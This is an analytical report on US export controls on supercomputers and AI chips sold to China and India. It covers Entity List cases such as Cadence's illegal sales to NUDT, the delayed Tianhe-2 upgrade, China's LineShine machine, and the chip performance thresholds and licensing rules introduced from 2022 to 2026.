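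In 2015 the bureau made its case against the four organisations in two sentences. The first concerned American parts in the Tianhe machines and was easy to check, because the makers of leading supercomputers usually disclose their processors. The second was that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The bureau did not say who believed this, what the evidence was, or which of the three centres it concerned. When it referred to the decision again four years later, it also cited "military simulation activities", which the original notice had not mentioned.

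The 2019 notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, was more specific. The bureau identified NUDT, the server maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan institute as the three leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. It wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users, and that a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Wuxi Jiangnan institute. The bureau cited no documents, but outsiders could at least try to check these claims. Its case against the three affiliates, including a server-chip designer, was based on their ownership links to Sugon, not on any work for the military.

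The same rule made NUDT's own listing stricter. In its explanation, the bureau mentioned only a new alias and four new addresses, but the revised entry also replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial.

The bureau's published case was weakest in 2021, when its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gave the same reason for all seven organisations. The "and/or" in that reason leaves unclear whether the Shenzhen centre, for instance, had helped a weapons programme or had supported the Chinese military in some other way. The Washington Post reported that week that Phytium, one of the chip designers, had used American design tools to make chips for a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. The bureau later cited that article in a case of its own.

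In October 2022 the government extended the restrictions to certain goods made abroad. Exporters now needed a licence to supply 28 organisations already on the list with foreign-made items that were the "direct product" of certain American software or technology, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bureau marks these organisations' entries with "footnote 4". The change matters most for companies such as Phytium, which design chips but rely on other companies' factories to make them. A factory in a third country may need American permission to fill their orders, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

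*Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gave all 12 organisations the same footnote. It was clearer than the 2021 notice because it gave a separate reason for each group. For example, it said that Nettrix and three other companies had provided Sugon with significant manufacturing capabilities.

None of these notices names a weapons project or cites evidence that an outsider could examine, plausibly because the evidence is secret. The bureau stated in 2015 that decisions to remove organisations could rely on classified and law-enforcement information that it could not publish, and decisions to add them presumably do too. Without public evidence, the listings are harder to audit than the old performance limits. GAO could compare the government's forecasts for Itanium servers with manufacturers' actual plans, but the 2021 notice contains no comparable claim about the Shenzhen centre.

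### The customer on Beiya Road

Sellers check customers against the list by name and address, but a customer may have several of each. By 2019 the bureau had found NUDT buying goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", with four addresses that were missing from its entry. "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defence science and technology", so a Chinese speaker would probably have recognised the university, but a program that compared English names could have missed it.

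NUDT also had an account with Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design tools. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC, since 2002. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the subsidiary's records gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the NUDT campus.

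Between September 2015 and September 2020 the subsidiary sold or lent CSCC goods worth $45.3 million in 56 transactions. The goods were hardware and software for designing and testing chips, and ready-made designs for parts of chips. The government controlled most of them only for anti-terrorism reasons, and some were not on any control list. The sales were illegal because of who the buyer was, since an ordinary Chinese company could normally have bought the same goods without a licence.

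Cadence's staff knew a lot about the buyer. On the day of the 2015 listing, the company's export control officer told employees that sales to NUDT would need licences, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Three months later the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed equipment on what one of them called a "military based campus".

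Senior staff outside the sales team also missed or ignored warnings. In August 2016 the vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote to another executive that CSCC made chips for the Tianhe supercomputer. The subsidiary then sold CSCC more than $43 million of goods. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that the transactions involved no prohibited user or use. The following year a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the customer in English and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and exports worth another $15.6 million followed.

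Cadence's American lawyers stopped the sales in September 2020, after a change in export rules led them to examine customers more closely. The company then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, which one employee described as "the same customer". It transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021. On 31 March it put Phytium on hold, eight days before the Commerce Department added Phytium to the Entity List too.

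In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls, subject to a judge's approval. Its penalties totalled more than $140 million after the Justice and Commerce departments credited some of each other's penalties. The total was about three times the value of the transactions with CSCC, and proportionally more than Silicon Graphics paid over its sale to Chelyabinsk-70.

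Cadence's five years of illegal sales are weaker evidence against listing than they might seem. The company had enough information to stop selling in 2015, and without the listing most or all of the sales would probably have been legal. But the bureau did not add CSCC to NUDT's entry until June 2022, so for more than seven years a distributor who had never visited the campus could have checked the customer's name against the list and found no match.

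Closing a customer's account may not be enough either. Because of gaps in Cadence's systems, Huawei and two other companies downloaded Cadence software after they were added to the Entity List, though they did not receive the keys needed to use most of it.

### Subsidiaries and new companies

The Commerce Department added Inspur Group, a major Chinese cloud computing company, to the Entity List in March 2023 but did not name its subsidiaries. Chip companies were unsure whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. The newsletter Sinocism called this a known loophole. The department closed it two years later by adding six subsidiaries to the list.

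One of those six entries contains eight aliases and 19 addresses. The addresses include 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road, all in Jinan. These are probably the same street, since "Langchao" is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave".

In September 2025 the bureau tried to cover subsidiaries with a general rule, the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed organisations owned a combined 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

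In 2019, such a rule would probably have covered two of Sugon's affiliates as soon as the committee listed Sugon. Sugon was the majority owner of Higon, which was the majority owner of the chip designer Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit. Higon also had a "substantial" share in Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics through a joint venture, but an exporter would have needed the exact percentage to tell whether the rule applied.

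An ownership test does not cover a new company that works with a listed one but belongs to someone else. Sinocism described Nettrix as an "effective cutout", or stand-in, for Sugon. The bureau said it listed Nettrix for its manufacturing for Sugon and its exascale work, and did not cite ownership. It described Phytium as a separate company with connections to NUDT. The committee would still have to identify such companies one by one. A listed owner could also sell enough shares to fall below 50 percent.

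The bureau suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year on 10 November 2025, after only six weeks in force, under a trade deal between President Trump and President Xi. In return, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. This concession suggests that China expected the rule to do harm.

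In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, sellers do not need to treat an unlisted foreign subsidiary as listed, even if a listed company owns all of it. They must still obey other controls, and they cannot supply the subsidiary if they know it will pass the goods to its listed parent.

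### One centre, many users

The US government may know that a national supercomputing centre is buying a machine without knowing who will use it. The centres' Entity List entries suggest a mixture of civilian work. The Guangzhou centre's address is at Sun Yat-sen University, the Shenzhen centre is also called the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, and one of the Zhengzhou centre's addresses is a room in a university's Institute of Drug Research.

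A centre might spend 95% of its computing time on weather forecasts and 5% on warhead simulations. Officials cannot approve processors for the forecasts alone, because the same processors can run the simulations. Even if the centre reserved the new processors for forecasting, it could give the weapons designers more time on the old ones. This is a strong argument for restricting the whole centre, though doing so also denies American parts to forecasters who may know nothing about the weapons work.

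Case-by-case review offers a compromise, because officials could approve a replacement cooling pump, say, but refuse new processors. They could also attach conditions to a licence, such as inspections and usage logs, but both had been weak safeguards in earlier sales. If officials cannot rely on such conditions, they have to choose between supplying all of a centre's users and supplying none.

The government has treated the centres differently. A University of Georgia copy of the list that includes changes from June 2020 shows the Guangzhou centre still under case-by-case review. The four centres that the committee added in 2021 faced a presumption of denial from the start, and the bureau did not explain the difference. It also did not estimate in either notice how much of any centre's time went to military work. The published reasons for listing the Shenzhen centre would fit either a military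 facility with some civilian users or a civilian one with a few military users.

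## Whether denial delayed rival supercomputers

The Entity List can keep American processors out of a Chinese centre, but the centre's scientists may still get comparable computing power elsewhere. A refusal to sell can have four effects, and people who argue about whether controls work often confuse them.

- Denial: the buyer never gets the machine or an equivalent. The evidence would be that the buyer still lacked comparable computing power many years later.
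- Delay: the buyer gets comparable power, but later. Showing this takes a realistic schedule from before the refusal and a measured result to compare with it.
- Higher cost: the buyer spends more for the same power, in money, electricity or the time of engineers who have to rewrite programs. Budgets, energy use and the speed of real programs would show it.
- Domestic substitution: the buyer's country makes what it would otherwise have imported. A home-made machine does not prove this by itself, since the country might have built it anyway.

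One refusal can have several of these effects. If a buyer's own country supplies a replacement three years late, critics of the controls can cite the replacement and defenders can cite the delay.

### India's PARAM

India already had its own supercomputer on the market when it gave up on the Bangalore institute's Cray in December 1992. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government-backed society, had been selling the PARAM since 1991. By the mid-1990s C-DAC had sold 30, four of them abroad, according to Martin and Raghuram.

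Part of India's supercomputer development has been attributed directly to American restrictions. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which is India's main nuclear laboratory, and a defence research group built their own machines because the United States had barred the use of Crays for space and nuclear research. An institute in Bangalore and the National Aerospace Laboratories followed.

India still needed foreign chips. C-DAC built the first PARAM from transputers, processors that the British company Inmos made for parallel computing. India could therefore get around being denied Crays, but it would have struggled if every Western supplier had refused to sell it processors.

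The latest PARAM of the mid-1990s had a speed of 2 gigaflops, or two billion arithmetic operations per second. Martin and Raghuram write that it was theoretically ten times as powerful as Cray's J-90. That implies a speed of 0.2 gigaflops for the J-90, which was probably the speed of just one of its processors, so the comparison overstated the PARAM's advantage.

The PARAM was also harder to use, because customers had to adapt their programs to it. India's weather centre had some of its Cray forecasting programs adapted for three Indian machines. Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the PARAM version, said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that the PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. Both men had an interest in the dispute, since Bhasin had moved to Silicon Graphics-Cray and Bhatkar was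 selling the PARAM.

The customers' plans are better evidence. Once Washington relaxed its restrictions, BARC planned to buy a Cray, and the weather centre reportedly did too. The head of BARC's computer division said it needed one for high-speed jobs, which its own computers could not run without modification. These scientists already had an Indian supercomputer but still thought a Cray was worth buying, so being refused one had probably slowed their work or made it harder.

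People who consider the refusal a failure can point to the 30 sales and an industry that might not otherwise have existed. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that once Indian institutes could buy Crays, they would neglect developing their own machines, and the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model. If he was right, the restrictions had been keeping the Indian programme going.

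The opposing argument is that the refusal was meant to delay India by years, and did. The dates give this only limited support. Cray built the Bangalore machine around 1990, and the PARAM was on sale in 1991. If the two were equally useful, the institute lost about a year. It lost more if its programs ran as badly on a PARAM as Bhasin said the weather programs did.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 don't settle the argument, since a basic weapon needs no supercomputer.

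### The Tianhe-2 upgrade

The delay is easier to estimate in China because NUDT, the defence university that developed the Tianhe machines, had a known plan for Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou. The machine had led the TOP500 ranking since June 2013. Its theoretical peak was 54.9 petaflops (54.9 million billion operations per second), and it reached 33.9 petaflops on the Linpack test.

Much of that speed came from Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, extra processors that do arithmetic for the main ones. NUDT planned to install the next generation, Knights Landing. The Next Platform reported that these would add 45 petaflops and raise the peak above 100 in time for the November 2015 ranking. eWeek cited reports of a target above 110.

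In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply these projects through the Chinese server maker Inspur. Intel applied and the department refused, according to a company statement that WikiChip quotes.

NUDT then turned to its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. In 2015 it expected to install the chips in 2016, but HPCwire (2017) reported from a conference in China that the upgrade was only about 25 percent complete in September 2017. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared in the June 2018 ranking at 61.4 petaflops, according to TOP500 (2018).

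That was 31 months after the original target, but the refusal probably did not cause all of the delay. Intel did not formally launch Knights Landing until June 2016, so NUDT might well have missed November 2015 even with a licence. About two years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay the refusal caused.

The refusal also sped up domestic substitution. According to WikiChip, NUDT was already planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban and then accelerated the work. The substitution was only partial. Feldman (2017) reported in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* that each computer in the new system would still have two Intel Xeons as its main processors.

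The upgrade raised power consumption by less than 4 percent, so electricity was not a significant extra cost. The Next Platform expected software to be the harder problem, because NUDT had to provide new programming tools and users had to adapt their applications to an unfamiliar chip.

### A faster machine in Wuxi

While the Tianhe-2 upgrade in Guangzhou was delayed, China installed a faster supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, at the national centre in Wuxi. It took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2016 with 93 petaflops. TOP500 (2016) described its processors as "designed and made in China". Its theoretical peak of 125.4 petaflops exceeded the target for the upgrade, so China had the planned computing power seven months after the upgrade's original date, though on a different kind of processor.

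TaihuLight performed less well on work that depends on moving data. On HPCG, a test designed to reflect such work, it reached 0.37 petaflops, about 0.3 percent of its peak. Japan's older K computer reached 0.60 petaflops. Simulations that constantly fetched data from memory would have gained much less from TaihuLight than its Linpack result suggests.

The listing of the Tianhe centres in February 2015 can hardly explain TaihuLight, which appeared sixteen months later. That is very little time to design a new processor, manufacture it and install more than 40,000 of them. The Next Platform was already asking in 2015 why NUDT didn't replace its Intel processors with China's ShenWei ones. The United States did not add TaihuLight's own centre, in Wuxi, to the Entity List until 2021. China was therefore developing its own processors for a centre that American companies could still supply, although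 its planners may have expected the restrictions to spread.

Most Chinese supercomputers still used American processors. In June 2018, China had 206 of the 500 ranked systems, and Intel supplied the processors for 476 of the 500. At least 182 Chinese systems therefore used Intel processors, even if all 24 systems without them were Chinese.

### The exascale machines

In 2017, according to Feldman, China planned to have an exascale computer, one that reaches 1,000 petaflops, in 2019 or 2020. It has since built at least three machines that are exascale according to researchers or published specifications, but only one has a TOP500 result.

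| Machine | Date | Peak (petaflops) | Linpack (petaflops) | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | Ranked June 2013 | 54.9 | 33.9 | Intel |
| Sunway TaihuLight | Ranked June 2016 | 125.4 | 93 | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2A | Ranked June 2018 | about 95 | 61.4 | Intel, with Chinese accelerators |
| New Sunway | In use by 2021 | about 1,416 | Not ranked | Chinese |
| CNIS | Described April 2026 | "Exascale" | Not ranked | 64-core host processors, with accelerators |
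| LineShine | Unveiled April 2026, ranked June 2026 | 2,736 | 2,198 | Chinese design, Arm-based |

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a scientific paper based on work done on the new Sunway, reports that the machine has 102,400 processors, each with a peak of 13.824 teraflops (trillion operations per second). Multiplying these figures gives a peak of about 1,416 petaflops for the whole machine. If it achieved the same share of its peak on the Linpack benchmark as TaihuLight did, it would reach about 1,050 petaflops.

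In November 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for work on the new Sunway. Frontier became the first American machine to pass an exaflops in the ranking in 2022. China may therefore have reached exascale first, though a year or two behind its own schedule. NUDT has reportedly built another exascale machine, Tianhe-3, which, like the new Sunway, has no ranked result.

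LineShine belongs to the Shenzhen centre, which the Commerce Department had blacklisted in April 2021. Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). Three years later it replaced El Capitan, which the United States uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, as the fastest ranked computer. It kept first place in November 2026, when the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026).

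Five years on the Entity List did not stop the Shenzhen centre from getting a supercomputer, though the listing may have raised its costs. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts LineShine at 52.07 gigaflops per watt and El Capitan at 60.94, so LineShine uses about 17 percent more electricity for the same arithmetic. It draws 42.2 megawatts, where a machine as efficient as El Capitan would need about 36. The extra electricity is a modest expense, but the cost of the chips and their design is unknown.

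LineShine came first on HPCG, where TaihuLight had done badly, but it is weaker at the less precise arithmetic common in AI. On a test that allows such arithmetic, it reached 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. LineShine has no separate AI accelerators, and *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (Reuters, 2026) suggests that export controls on chip-making tools are the likely reason. The chief designer, Yutong Lu, presents this as a deliberate choice, a new design that builds acceleration into the main processors. Both explanations could be true.

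Lu had earlier designed the Tianhe systems at NUDT. An export ban on processors could not take away that experience, and blacklisting one organisation does not stop its engineers from working for another.

### Who makes the processors

A country can design its own processors and still depend on foreign factories to make them. LineShine's processor, the LX2, follows the Armv9 standard, which the British company Arm developed. Dongarra writes that its manufacturer and fabrication process are "not stated". The Tom's Hardware article *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* concludes by elimination that the Chinese company SMIC probably made it, with a process in the 7-nanometre class.

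SMIC has improved without the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print the finest patterns. According to Tom's Hardware, its newest process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 108 million for a comparable process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. But SMIC has to print some layers in several steps, which raises the cost and the risk of faulty chips.

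LineShine's Linpack run used 45,360 processors. If SMIC made them, it can supply one very large supercomputer, but that does not show it could make millions of such chips at a competitive price. Export controls might therefore do more to limit the number of fast computers China has than the speed of its best one.

Other Chinese chip designers still rely on TSMC. In November 2026, a rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show that their chips did not need a licence. As a result, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, affecting chips made with processes about ten years old (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). These chips go into products such as phones and cars, so the pause is weak evidence about supercomputers, but it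 suggests that some designers had not moved to Chinese factories even for older technology.

### Fewer machines in the ranking

China had 206 systems in the June 2018 TOP500 ranking, and the United States had 124. By November 2026, China had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). These counts alone do not show that export controls nearly destroyed Chinese supercomputing.

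But the ranking covers only computers whose owners submit results. Reuters reports that China stopped submitting in 2023, after years of American controls. TechSpot attributes the decision to worsening relations, but neither outlet cites a Chinese official explaining it. China had already withheld at least one major machine, the new Sunway, which was in use by 2021.

Chinese centres had good reason to disclose less, because American officials had used public information against them. The 2015 listing cited the American parts in the Tianhe machines, and the 2019 listing cited Sugon's own acknowledgement of military users. A centre that named the factory making its processors could expose that factory to American pressure. The listings probably contributed to the secrecy, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the wider rivalry.

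Outsiders now learn about some machines from scientific papers, which have to describe the hardware used to produce their results. The flame simulation paper of August 2025 mentioned a 256-node "LS pilot system" with LX2 processors, eight months before Shenzhen unveiled LineShine. In April 2026, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* disclosed the 5,632-node China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS).

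Such papers are an unreliable substitute for a ranking. The April paper gave LineShine's full size as 20,480 nodes, but the number of processor cores in the June Linpack run implies 22,680. Papers also tend to report theoretical peak speeds and the speed of one specialised program, which cannot be compared directly with a Linpack result.

Export controls look more effective than they are if China hides its best machines, and useless if it then publishes only its greatest success. Addison Snell, who heads a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that China's decision to submit LineShine surprised him more than the machine's speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought China wanted to persuade the world that export controls don't work.

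Jon Peddie Research, a consultancy, wrote that LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC ambitions". That is correct, but the controls may still have slowed China's programme or made it more expensive.

American totals are incomplete too. Most large cloud companies don't submit their AI computers for ranking, and Reuters cites researchers who found that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Goodrich estimated that LineShine would not make the top five if those companies submitted theirs.

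Secrecy also makes it harder to choose a performance threshold. In 2006 American agencies used Chinese clusters in the TOP500 ranking as evidence of what China could already build. The November 2026 ranking included a new China Telecom system with processors from Hygon, one of the Sugon affiliates blacklisted in 2019. Hygon's chips had last appeared in November 2018, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). During those eight years, its customers may have had no computers fast enough to qualify, or they may have had some but not reported them.

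### A $22,000 order in Jinan

Listed centres may also still be buying American products. On 17 June 2026 a Chinese government procurement site announced the winning bid to supply AI workstations and graphics cards to the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, listed since 2021. The seller, a company in Tianjin, offered Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card and DGX Spark desktop AI computer, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026).

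The announcement is weaker evidence than the article's title suggests. The quantity was "one batch" and the price was 148,500 yuan, about $22,000, which would buy only a few such products. Nvidia makes special versions of the RTX 5090 for China, and the announcement did not specify the version. Above all, a winning bid does not prove that the goods arrived.

The DGX Spark is on general sale in China, but a seller needs a licence to supply one to the Jinan centre because the centre is listed. The United States can punish Nvidia or an American distributor for ignoring that requirement much more easily than it can punish a reseller in Tianjin. If the sale went through, it shows that a listed centre could get small amounts of restricted equipment from a local dealer, but not that it could get tens of thousands of processors for a supercomputer.

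### What would have happened without the controls

Measuring a delay exactly would require knowing when China or India would have had the same computing power if the United States had sold them the machines. No one can know that, and every comparison used in its place has a flaw.

One way to estimate the delay caused by an export denial is to compare the buyer's planned completion date with the actual one. This works fairly well for Tianhe-2, because NUDT had chosen a particular Intel chip and a date. But supercomputer projects often run late without any export ban, so this method tends to exaggerate the denial's effect.

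Germany faced no restrictions on buying American chips. Its JUPITER Booster, Europe's fastest computer, uses Nvidia chips and reaches 1.000 exaflops, less than half the speed of LineShine in Shenzhen. Free access to American chips is evidently not enough to build the fastest machine, and China built it without that access. Money and political will may matter more. The comparison does not show what Shenzhen could have built with its own budget and American chips.

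According to Johnston, a joint study by the American and Russian science academies found in 1991 that Russian manufacturers had not yet matched Intel's 386 processor, which was by then in almost every American desktop computer. Four decades of Western embargo probably contributed to the gap, as did the Soviet planned economy, which had trouble producing many kinds of advanced goods. The size of the gap is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

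Domestic substitution has the same problem. Without the 2014 refusal, NUDT would probably have installed Knights Landing and developed the Matrix-2000 more slowly, or it might have abandoned it, as Raju feared Indian institutes would abandon their own machines. TaihuLight would almost certainly have been built anyway.

Knowing exactly how long the controls delayed a computer would not show how long they delayed a weapon. If a Chinese warhead study in late 2015 needed a peak of 50 petaflops, its designers could have used the existing Tianhe-2, and the refusal would not have affected the study. If it needed 90 petaflops, they could have waited until June 2016 and rewritten their programs for TaihuLight, or waited until 2018 for Tianhe-2A. They could also have accepted a cruder simulation and finished the study on time.

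## Performance limits return for AI chips, joined to rules about users

Putting a supercomputing centre on the Entity List does not stop other Chinese buyers from ordering the same chips. In October 2022 the US government therefore began requiring a licence to export chips above a set performance level to anyone in China. The Entity List stayed in force alongside the new limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains why judging each buyer was no longer enough. China was working to remove the barriers between civilian research and its arms industry under a policy called military-civil fusion, which made it harder to tell what a product was for. The bureau made this point about Americans who help produce advanced chips in China, who now needed a licence even if they could not determine the chips' precise end use. The same reasoning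 applies to selling finished chips, and American computer companies had faced the same difficulty with Chinese customers in the 1990s.

### Speed and interconnection

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two limits:

- Speed: its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.
- Interconnection: it could exchange data with other chips at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, a figure that appears in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

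Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles allows a single limit to cover different lengths. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can usually do about 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and it scores 4,800 either way. Under CTP, the measure used in the 1990s, a processor could get a higher rating just by handling shorter numbers.

CTP had also mostly ignored the connections between processors. These connections matter a great deal in training, when an AI model learns from data, because developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

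Nvidia's A100 chip does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4 percent above the first limit, and its interconnection ran at exactly the second limit, 600 gigabytes per second. Officials probably chose both limits with this chip in mind.

The bureau said it would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial. It had imposed the control without US allies, and promised to replace it with a multilateral control if a group such as Wassenaar adopted one.

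### Counting every processor in the room

The same rule defined "supercomputer" for the first time since the government dropped the word from its regulations in 1996. KPMG quotes the definition as a computing system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Racks 6.5 feet high covering a floor 80 feet by 80 feet would fill that volume.

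This definition covers the clusters that had undermined the old limits, because it counts every processor within the volume, however the processors are connected. An A100 can reach 19.5 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so 5,129 of them exceed 100 petaflops. A Chinese customer with eight in each server would pass that threshold with its 642nd server.

The definition is part of an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence to supply certain listed items if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China, even if its own shipment is a small part of the machine. In 2023 the bureau extended the requirement to Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes and include China.

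A buyer could still get around the definition by spreading its machines out. If the 642 servers occupied twice the volume, each 41,600 cubic feet would hold only about 50 petaflops. The buyer would need more floor space and longer cables but could use the same equipment.

The definition also suits AI poorly, because AI relies mostly on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, one of the leading AI models when it was released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. By the chip's published specifications, the cluster had a combined peak of about 137 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic and about 2 in 64-bit, too little to qualify as a supercomputer.

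### Chips designed to the limit

DeepSeek could buy H800s legally at first because the 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both its processing and interconnection limits. Nvidia could therefore sell any chip in China after slowing the chip's interconnection. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it announced the A800, an A100 with interconnection reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made a similar change to the H100, which had about three times the A100's processing score, and called the result the H800.

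The bureau answered with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. It dropped the interconnection limit and based the control on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. The A100 can do 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 has the same TPP because Nvidia had not changed the chip's arithmetic speed.

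| Chip | TPP | Interconnection (gigabytes per second) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

With a limit on TPP alone, manufacturers could have redesigned their products again, selling several small chips instead of one large one. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip is over the main limit if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

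The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have the same density and a TPP of 1,664, so it would still need a licence. If Nvidia cut it into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248, below the minimum. Performance density thus makes it harder, but not impossible, to avoid the limit by using many small chips.

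The 2023 rule also set a lower tier, for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship some of these chips without a licence after notifying the bureau, much as they had notified it of computer sales to Tier 3 countries from 1998.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below this tier. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3 percent under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was under 3.2. It had 15 percent of the H100's TPP but could move data to and from memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed matters most when running a trained model, because the chip then often spends more time fetching data than calculating. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips use, but the H20 remained below the chip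 limits.

When exporters complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too suddenly, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. But the interconnection limit still left them about a year to stock up on the redesigned A800 chips.

Companies had other complaints about the 2022 rule. One told the bureau that only a small group of specialists could understand it. Another said that it affected tens of millions of products and technologies, each of which somebody had to analyse or label. The bureau disagreed with the first complaint but simplified the calculations. TPP is easier to calculate than CTP was, although an exporter now also needs to know the chip's area.

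### Who could get a licence for China

The 2023 rule combined the new measure with a test of the buyer. It extended the licence requirement beyond China to several groups of countries. Officials would presume approval for sales to most of the newly covered countries, but denial for sales to Macau and the D:5 countries. The presumption of approval also did not apply to a company elsewhere if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company could therefore no longer expect to get a licence by ordering chips through a subsidiary in another covered country.

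The government did not always follow its own limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, even though the chip was below both tiers. It reversed its position in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States.

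A January 2026 rule turned this into licensing policy. The bureau replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualified, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nine months earlier, the government had stopped sales of a chip with less than a sixth of that TPP.

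Unlike the limits of the 1990s, the January rule restricted quantity as well as speed. An exporter could send China at most half as much of a product, measured by total TPP, as it sold to American customers. The rule also required independent testing of the chips in the United States and required Chinese recipients to have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

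### Renting the chips instead

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country over the internet. For years, a data centre could legally let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could have shipped to that company without a licence. The bureau decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power through a cloud service was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

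In the 1980s, the United States and Japan agreed to keep scientists from embargoed countries away from supercomputers that the two countries had sold abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 again covers access as well as delivery. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips, or computers containing them, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies.

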